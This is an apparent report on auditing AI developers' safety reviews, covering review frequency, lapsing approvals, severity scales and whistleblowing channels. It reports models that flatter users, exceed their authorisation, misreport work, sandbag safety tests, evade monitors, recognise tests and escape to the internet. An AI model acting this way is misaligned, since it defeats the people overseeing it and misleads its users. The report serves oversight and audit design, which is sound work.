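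A test can also stop working because the model recognises it. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. In one OpenAI study, models that often tried to work out what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A reviewer could therefore still use such a test to compare two models, even if it no longer gives a reliable estimate of how often either will misbehave.

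### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

How quickly a review goes out of date depends partly on how fast the developer's models improve. The most detailed public evidence on that speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people on the work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

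METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It used an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic had adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was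 not the cause, and guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a company that used to review its models every six months would need to review them about every 3.2 months to have the same amount of progress between reviews. The ends of METR's interval correspond to 2.1 and 4 months. Even at the lower figure of 1.4, the company would need to shorten the gap to a little over four months.

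The estimate also depended on which models METR counted. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the unreleased models' codenames. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

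A few tenths matter here because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. The company considers its models past the threshold for automated research if progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise expect in two. If a risk report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must have the report reviewed externally.

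In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading its larger study, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

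Readers cannot settle this themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, a reviewer can see that "just under two" was never going to last, since an increase of less than 2% would bring 1.97 to the threshold. A result that close should expire within weeks, or the company should act as though its models had already crossed the threshold.

### How often to audit

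Gomez and colleagues distinguish between how often auditors revise their plan and how often they audit each area in it. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires a new risk assessment for the plan at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a quarterly review. A lot can change even between quarterly reviews. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still directed the model closely. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

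For the audits themselves, they compare four schedules:

| Schedule | How it works | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Auditors examine high-risk areas every year and others every one to three years | Governance and stable systems | Findings can go out of date months before the next audit |
| Semi-annual or quarterly | Auditors return to a few high-risk areas several times a year | Models and fast-changing systems, especially after an incident or a jump in capability | Takes up a lot of staff time, and is rare even in other high-risk industries |
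| Ad hoc | Auditors carry out a focused review in six to eight weeks | A new kind of jailbreak, or a release without the required sign-off | Gives only limited assurance, and may interrupt people who are dealing with an incident |
| Continuous | Software checks controls all the time or nearly so | Logs, access controls and monitoring | Needs specialists and investment, and somebody has to check the software |

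Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about models to go out of date fastest, because attackers find new jailbreaks and engineers change prompts and architectures. Logging and access controls change more slowly, and the researchers expect governance findings to last longest because companies seldom change who has authority over what.

These judgements date from December 2025, and the last one looks optimistic for 2026. Anthropic published four versions of its scaling policy in the first 29 months, then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026. An auditor who checked compliance in January 2026 would have used rules that the company replaced a month later. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but even if the full audit stays annual, someone should spend an afternoon rereading the old governance findings whenever the policy changes.

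The slower schedules don't work very well for models at Anthropic's pace. If each of the three internal models was finished in the middle of its reported period, they were about five or six weeks apart. An ad hoc review that began when one model was finished would often end after the next was ready. Auditors can't examine every model in full at that rate, so they should spend most of their time checking whether the process for testing models works. Challengers and automated checks have to handle each new version.

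### Seven months between risk reports

Under Anthropic's rules, the evidence in one risk report can be about seven months old by the time the next is published. The company publishes these reports every three to six months, and each covers models and safeguards as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published every three months and used the publication date as the coverage date, the evidence would never be more than three months old.

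METR's reference to the models of July 15 suggests that this was the coverage date of the August report. On that assumption, the slowest schedule the policy allows would look like this:

| Date | What happens | Age of the July 15 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 15, 2026 | Coverage date | 0 |
| August 14 | Last day to publish the report | 30 days |
| August or September | Model 3 finishes training | 2 to 11 weeks |
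| September or October | Model 4 finishes training | 7 to 15 weeks |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review | 16 weeks |
| February 14, 2027 | Last day to publish the next report | 7 months |

Model 2 finished in July, so it could fall before or after the coverage date. Models 3 and 4 came later. At METR's estimated rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in seven months as it used to make in 13.

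Developers don't necessarily use a model that has finished training, but Anthropic's staff were using at least one new model. In informal polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence of how much the company had sped up. That seems right, but the polls are much better evidence that staff were using the model.

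Anthropic partly addresses this problem with off-cycle updates, which are analyses of individual models between its regular reports. It must publish one when it launches a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For a model that clearly qualifies, the 30-day deadline could cut the wait for an analysis from several months to a few weeks. In its next full report, Anthropic must then review its decisions to deploy such models internally and state whether those decisions still seem reasonable.

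The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, though, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. A team could use a model for two months before anyone determined that its risks were significantly greater. An auditor can compare the date of that determination with the date the model first appears in the internal usage logs.

The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, so a model that became much better at biology would not require an update to the risk report until its public release. Neither rule mentions new tools, wider access or weaker safeguards. Anthropic could decide that one of these had made an internal model significantly riskier, but an engineer who turns off a filter has no reason to consider whether the report needs updating.

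Small increases can add up too. Anthropic can treat the risk analysis in a system card as the new point of comparison. If five successive models were each 10% riskier than the one before, nobody might consider any single increase significant, but the fifth would be 61% riskier than the starting model. The reviewer should compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full review.

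Anthropic may also publish more than it has to. ETV Bharat reported that when METR's study came out, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The extra report would help, but a board should not rely on reports that management can choose not to write.

### Reviews at each stage, and a 14-day wait

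Under the process that OpenAI described in November 2026, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access. After internal deployment, employees can let a model use the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a summary of what OpenAI published.

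OpenAI also wants checks within the research stage. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this and described full safety cases as a goal.

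Stage reviews handle new weights and wider access better than scheduled reviews do, because the review has to come before the change. They work less well while a model stays in one stage. A model might spend months in internal use while staff add tools, rewrite its instructions and connect it to more systems, all without moving it to a new stage. Between reviews, OpenAI relies on monitoring and other safeguards. It has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast, but before the Hugging Face breach staff took about eight weeks from the first warning to contain the problem, and almost all of that time passed before anyone gave the order.

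OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. An auditor should find out whether a stage review led to that decision, because this could be a good example of a review changing what the company did.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A delay makes sense at this point because a model that helps build its successor could pass on a problem before anyone finds it.

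Two weeks is enough to rerun important tests and look for fairly common failures. If staff could run the model on 2,000 realistic tasks a day, they would have about a 94% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, but under a 3% chance of seeing one that happens once in a million. The wait is also too short for an outside review. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have taken at least three weeks, and its study of the company's pace took 11 weeks. Because the wait applies to capabilities research, it would not by itself keep a new model out of other sensitive internal work.

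The 14-day pause will be much more useful if staff have to finish specific tests during it. Otherwise the model may go into use with the same evidence as before. The company should choose the tests in advance and extend the pause until staff have finished them.

### An approval that can lapse

A developer can make its reviews last longer by recording exactly what each one covers. Suppose the company with the coding agent fixed the problems its reviewer found, the improved monitor caught 49 of 50 disguised changes, and the chief executive approved the agent from March 1. The approval should include a fingerprint of the weights, the versions of the agent's instructions and tools, its permissions, the safeguards with their settings, and the people who may use it. The approval covers the agent only in that setting, so another team would need a new one to put the same weights into a customer product.

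The company should also agree beforehand which changes to the model end the approval, because an engineer who has to decide this under deadline pressure will probably judge the change to be minor even if it isn't.

| Change | What happens to the approval | What the team or reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a little extra training | Does not cover the new version | Rerun the deciding tests and review the argument again |
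| Internet access, new credentials or more users | Does not cover the wider access | Test the agent with that access before allowing it |
| A safeguard switched off or loosened | Ends at once | Restore the safeguard or stop the agent |
| A safeguard tightened | Continues | Make the change now and test it within five working days |
| A new tool or instructions, with no new permissions | Continues for five working days | Rerun the deciding tests |
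| Behaviour that the review assumed would not happen | Suspended | The challenger decides whether the argument still holds |
| A test that is too easy, or that the agent recognises | Continues for up to 30 days | Replace the test, or find other evidence for the claim |
| A corrected spelling mistake in the instructions | Continues | Record it |

A safeguard that gets stronger has its own row because engineers might put off fixing a monitor if every change to it meant stopping the agent. They should still test the repair, since a change intended to tighten a safeguard can break it.

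Software can compare the running configuration with the approved one every night and alert the challenger to any difference. This check could have found the setting that turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers, as long as it read the settings on every platform. It should compare the agent with the version the reviewer approved, not with the previous night's, or a series of small changes will go unnoticed.

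Configuration checks don't detect new behaviour, so somebody also has to watch what the agent does. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also has models continue the same fixed set of real conversations, which compares them more fairly than using traffic from different months. For agents, another language model simulates the tools' responses. These may reveal that the situation is a test, so real use still needs to be watched after a good result.

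The deciding tests are the ones the approval depended on. For the coding agent, these check whether the monitor catches disguised changes, whether engineers notice planted ones, and whether any change takes effect without an approval. The third is a count from the code records and can run every night. For the first two, the reviewer should write some new examples each time, because staff tune a monitor to examples they have seen and old tests can leak into a model's training data.

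On April 10, the team finishes a retrained version of the agent. The monitor catches only 41 of its 50 disguised changes, and the reviewer had required 48. The new version has to wait, but the old one can stay in use under its own approval while engineers improve the monitor. That approval ends on May 31 even if nobody changes anything, because by then people may have discovered attacks or weaknesses that the reviewer did not know about in February.

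### The cost in delay and attention

Pauses can cause long delays. On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. For a company that finishes a model every five or six weeks, a pause of that length would take up more than a quarter of the time between models. OpenAI accepts that its safety-case process will slow releases and says the process will make the company more confident in them.

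Each routine review takes less work, but there are many more of them. Suppose a full review of the coding agent takes 20 person-days, rerunning the deciding tests takes three, and the team makes 12 changes a month. A full review after every change would take 240 person-days a month, or about 12 people working full time. If one change needs a full review, four need reruns and seven only need a log entry, the total is 32 person-days, which two people could handle. Saving this time depends on putting changes in the right category, so the challenger should check a few of the seven logged changes each month.

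Gomez and colleagues also warn of "assurance fatigue". Each audit brings interviews, document requests and repairs to follow up, often for the same safety engineers. People who have explained a system four times in a year may give the fifth auditor answers from last quarter. Reviewers tire too, and after approving 30 harmless updates they will probably read the next one faster. Software can collect logs without taking up anyone's time, and the team can batch ordinary changes so that one rerun every two weeks covers them all. Batching makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure, but the team can test the changes separately if the combined version fails.

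Delay is easiest to accept when an approved older version can do the work in the meantime. The company goes without some of the improvement for a week or two but keeps a working product. It loses much more when the problem affects the old version too, for example if the reviewer finds that both versions can recognise the tests used to approve them. The company may then have no approved version to go back to, and whoever decides has to choose between stopping the work and running an agent without good evidence that it is safe.

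## Turning findings into decisions and checking the reviewers

The reviewer of the coding agent found that 212 of January's 9,400 code changes had taken effect without an engineer's approval. The one-page review recorded this in a single entry. Before the chief executive could approve the agent's use from March 1, someone had to find the cause, fix it, check the fix and decide whether the company could accept any remaining risk.

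### One finding, from discovery to closure

The reviewer records the finding on February 4 (the details are again invented), with the rule, the evidence, the cause and the possible harm. The rule is that an engineer approves every change. The cause is that engineers had exempted a code-formatting tool from the rule, and somebody later copied the tool's permissions to the agent's account. A manager who had seen only the number might have reminded engineers to approve changes, which would have had no effect because the agent's account didn't need their approval.

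The reviewer rates the finding as critical because the argument for the agent's safety depended on approvals. The team can dispute the rating in writing, but the rating stands in the meantime. Otherwise, teams would have a reason to keep arguing until launch day. The owner is the head of developer tools, who controls the exemption and has the engineers to remove it. The deadline is February 16, which leaves time to try again before March 1 if the retest fails.

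An interim restriction also starts on February 4, allowing the agent to propose changes but not put them into effect. Without this restriction, about 80 more unapproved changes would go through before the deadline at January's rate.

On February 16 the owner reports that the exemption is gone. That report is first-line documentation, so a challenger who had no part in the repair tests whether it worked. The challenger checks all 2,100 changes from the following week and finds an approval for each. The challenger then tries to submit an unapproved change by each of the five available routes, and an emergency route meant for outages accepts it. Checking the week's changes had not revealed this because nobody used the route that week. The owner restricts the route to two on-call engineers, so the agent can no longer use it. On February 25, a second retest finds no route that accepts an unapproved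 change.

None of this shows whether the 212 earlier changes did any harm, so an engineer from another project reads them. Three had switched off failing tests, and the team turns those tests back on. Reading old changes takes a few days and is dull, so a company in a hurry is likely to skip it.

The on-call engineers can still change the training code without approval. The company keeps this emergency route because without it a broken training run could continue for hours. The challenger rates the remaining risk as medium, and the chief technology officer accepts it in a signed note. The note gives the reason and requires someone to check each use of the route the next working day. Both the note and the agent's approval expire on May 31. The head of developer tools could not have signed the note, because owners should not accept the risk left over from their own repairs.

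The register then lists the finding as "accepted" rather than "closed", so that managers cannot improve the company's closure rate by accepting risks instead of fixing controls.

### Which findings stop a release

A company should settle this before it is under pressure to meet a launch date. The scale below would fit the roles suggested earlier for a larger developer.

| Severity | Typical finding | Effect on a release | Who may accept the remaining risk |
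|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A safeguard that the safety argument depends on is missing or fails its test | Stops it | The chief executive in person, after the board committee has had two working days to object |
| High | The evidence for a deciding claim is too weak, or the team would not show its records | Stops it unless a restriction covers the gap | The decider, with the challenger's opinion attached |
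| Medium | A control has lapses that other controls would probably catch | None, if the owner repairs it within 90 days | An executive other than the owner |
| Low | A document is out of date | None | The owner's manager |

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider three ways a company could respond when it is breaking its own safety framework: delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even the most demanding approach they suggest requires compliance only in key areas. That seems right, because if a late form could stop a release, reviewers would come under pressure not to record it.

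Overrides are more disputed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives.

Taking away the override would make the group's advice binding, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and could respond by choosing more agreeable members. The short hold and written reasons suggested earlier would slow an override without abolishing it. But no executive should have the power to accept a breach of the law or a finding about their own conduct.

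### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

Reviewers can't always say how severe a concern is, or even describe it well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

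Before the launch, experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test that compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one.

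OpenAI had to decide whether to trust its metrics or its testers, and it launched the model because users seemed to like it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so both a sycophantic model and a good one would have scored well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one measure, so the company was partly grading the model on something it had trained the model to get. The testers' unease came from a different source, so OpenAI had good reason to give it more weight than its vagueness suggested.

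A vague worry doesn't necessarily justify cancelling a launch. OpenAI did not disclose how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had felt uneasy about most of those, their warning would have been weak evidence. A hold of a few days would have suited the evidence better. To check whether the worry was justified, a challenger could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written 100 more in which the user was wrong, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user.

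OpenAI went further and promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar issues as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a failed test

In September 2026 OpenAI blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done.

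The model was also better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within scope. OpenAI gave up an improvement visible to customers because of a fault many of them might have missed, which is a real change from April 2025.

However, the reviewers were in a much stronger position this time, because the model had performed poorly on tests of how well it followed instructions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The decision shows that poor results on behavioural tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would keep its promise to let reviewers' judgement override good results. Delay also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it.

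The release of GPT-6 Astra itself is a closer parallel to GPT-4o. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. According to Transformer, the company wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch" the model hiding its abilities. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "very worried" that the model was underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

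OpenAI released the model with extra monitoring. It is unclear whether anyone had recorded this worry as a finding beforehand, or whether an executive had accepted the risk in writing. An auditor could answer both questions from the release file.

The GPT-6.1 Astra finding also needed a retest. Engadget reported that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and train the same base model with rewards for the correct behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

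That is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than the model OpenAI rejected, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra. A board would want to see all three models' scores on the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with the pass mark. It would also want results on new tests, because OpenAI had trained for this behaviour and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

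Blocking a public release does not settle whether the company may use the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, but that the "extremely high bar" applied to what it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. The record of a blocking finding should therefore state separately whether staff may use the model, and with what restrictions.

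### When management resists a finding

Managers who dislike a finding can delay or weaken it without rejecting it, by questioning the sample, asking for another month or suggesting a lower severity. Fixed deadlines help prevent this. If the owner hasn't agreed to a repair within five working days, the finding could go to the decider, and after ten working days to the board committee. The reviewer then doesn't have to decide whether to go over a manager's head, which many people will avoid doing. The committee should see the reviewer's original wording beside management's reply, and the head of internal audit can explain the dispute to members without executives in the room.

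Engineers and researchers also notice problems, but few of them meet a director. Anthropic lists three channels for its staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its scaling policy.

The policy has fairly strong rules for reports of violations. Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, record what it finds and protect the person who made it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not the company considers them substantiated, so a manager can't keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Telling the public is optional. Any non-disparagement clause must leave current and former employees free to raise safety concerns.

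One improvement is that complaints about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must now reach at least one board member. Under the whistleblowing policy Anthropic published in December 2025, they went to the company's president. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing at AI companies, describes that earlier version.

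Employees still have reasons to be careful about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies. In 75% of successful whistleblowing cases in 2021, the person had first reported inside the company, but 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation, and a company can hardly punish somebody whose complaint it never heard about. They still suggest that a promise of protection isn't enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the company has actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

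Homewood and colleagues add that employees may stay silent not only out of fear but also because they expect nothing to change, worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or want to protect their pay. They cite a study in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, which is a concern at companies where most staff own shares.

In November 2026, Axios published a report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen sources. According to a summary in IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and in some tests staff found them difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees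 alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reports that employees feared executives would put profit first and had become "out of touch" with the risks.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

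Anonymous accounts like these can't show how common the worries are, or that the internal channels failed. The employees may have used the channels and disliked the answer, or they may not have trusted them. Their concern may also have been outside the channels' scope. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for breaches of the scaling policy, so an employee who thinks the company is building something too dangerous while following that policy has no breach to report. Companies need a protected route for that kind of objection too. Directors at both companies could compare the Axios report with the complaints they received in the same quarter. If they received none, staff probably don't trust the channel or don't think it is meant for them.

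### Testing the internal review from outside

In its scaling policy, Anthropic commits to an outside check of its procedures about once a year. Homewood and colleagues already listed this commitment in May 2025, so there has been time for at least one check. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result, and as of early December 2026 the company does not appear to have published one.

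An outside checker could confirm that a risk report reached the board, that at least 200 employees received the full text, and that the company gave its quarterly updates on complaints. This would catch skipped steps, and people tend to take more care when they expect a check. But a company can follow every procedure and still reach a poorly supported conclusion. A procedural check would not have revealed the weak evidence that METR found in Anthropic's February 2026 report.

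Homewood and colleagues call the first kind of check a compliance review and the second an adequacy review. They discuss only compliance, which is hard to judge because many commitments are vague. A reviewer can apply the framework as written, turn it into a list of specific controls, or score how mature each process is. For example, the reviewer could turn Anthropic's promise to investigate complaints "promptly" into a control requiring someone outside the team concerned to open a case within five working days, then check every case against it. Whoever writes the list of controls decides how strict the review will be, so the board, not the managers under review, should approve it.

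No single type of firm is well suited to the work. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and on handling sensitive information but low on AI expertise. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR high on AI expertise but low on compliance reviews. They suggest pairing the two. They also warn that a reviewer who wants to keep a large client, or sells it other services, may be too lenient. A company would do well to hire compliance reviewers who sell it no other services.

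The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues indicate how much an outside audit can establish. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors mainly examine a particular system for a limited time. They might confirm that a model refuses dangerous requests, but they would learn little about how well the company's own reviewers do their job. AAL-2 gives auditors more access to non-public information and covers risks across the whole company, so it is the lowest level at which an audit could properly test an internal review function. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers.

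An AAL-2 audit still can't rule out that the company deceived its auditors. It also goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would let companies correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. They would also use standard terms of engagement to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

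Evaluators who work inside the company for weeks or months, like the Apollo team at OpenAI, can see things that documents don't show. They can watch how staff handle an alert, ask why a finding has stayed open, and attack a control to see who notices. METR did some of this at Anthropic when it looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. According to the summary site 4o4-ai, only Anthropic received the full report. The public has to take most of such an exercise on trust. The evaluators also see only one period and the teams they work with, and they may come to like the people they are judging.

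With the board committee's permission, embedded evaluators could test the internal reviewers by planting, say, ten errors in a draft safety argument, such as an unsupported claim or a system missing from a list, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch seven, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the company would have to repeat the exercise to get a useful estimate. Someone must also remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the draft.

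### Signs of a weak review function

A board committee can monitor its reviewers with a few numbers, most of which come from the register of findings.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue findings | Critical or high findings past their original deadlines | Managers can extend deadlines, so count from the original date |
| Reopened findings | Many repairs fail the first retest | None will fail if the retests are too easy |
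| Overrides | Executives accept the same risk again every quarter | Zero may mean that reviewers object only when management already agrees |
| Reviews that change nothing | A year of releases without a delay, a condition or a corrected argument | Teams may fix problems in early drafts, so keep the drafts |
| Failures first found by outsiders | Customers, victims or journalists know before the reviewers do | The number depends on how hard outsiders look |
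| Time from first warning to restriction | Weeks rather than hours | The clock starts only when somebody records the warning |

Overrides are easy to undercount. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update might not have appeared in such a table, because the testers apparently made no formal objection. Reviewers should also log informal doubts and what the decision-maker did about them.

A long run of reviews that change nothing is fairly strong evidence of a problem. If one release in five needed a change, the chance that none of 12 releases did would be about 7%. OpenAI can cite GPT-6.1 Astra as a release that changed because of review. For reviews of documents, the committee can compare the versions before and after. METR made this possible for Anthropic's sabotage report by publishing reviews of both the original and revised texts.

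Response times can improve quickly. In the September 2026 incident that led OpenAI to pause training for 11 days, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had taken about eight weeks from the first warning to containment. One incident is a small sample, and staff were presumably on guard after the summer.

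The number of failures that outsiders find first is the hardest of these figures for a company to explain away. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and Anthropic learned about the stolen API key from a tip. The committee can also use outsiders' findings to estimate how many problems nobody has found. Suppose internal reviewers list 20 problems with a set of safeguards, and an outside team that hasn't seen the list finds 15. If 12 of those 15 are already on the internal list, the internal reviewers are catching roughly 80% of problems. If only six are, they are catching about 40%, which implies around 50 problems in total (20 × 15 ÷ 6). Together the two teams have found 29, so about 21 remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious problems.

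Auditors shouldn't be the only people who calculate these figures, since they have as much reason as any other team to look good. Once a year, the committee could ask an outsider to recalculate the figures from the register and repeat the retests for ten randomly chosen closed findings. If all ten repairs still work, the committee can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the closed findings have stayed fixed.
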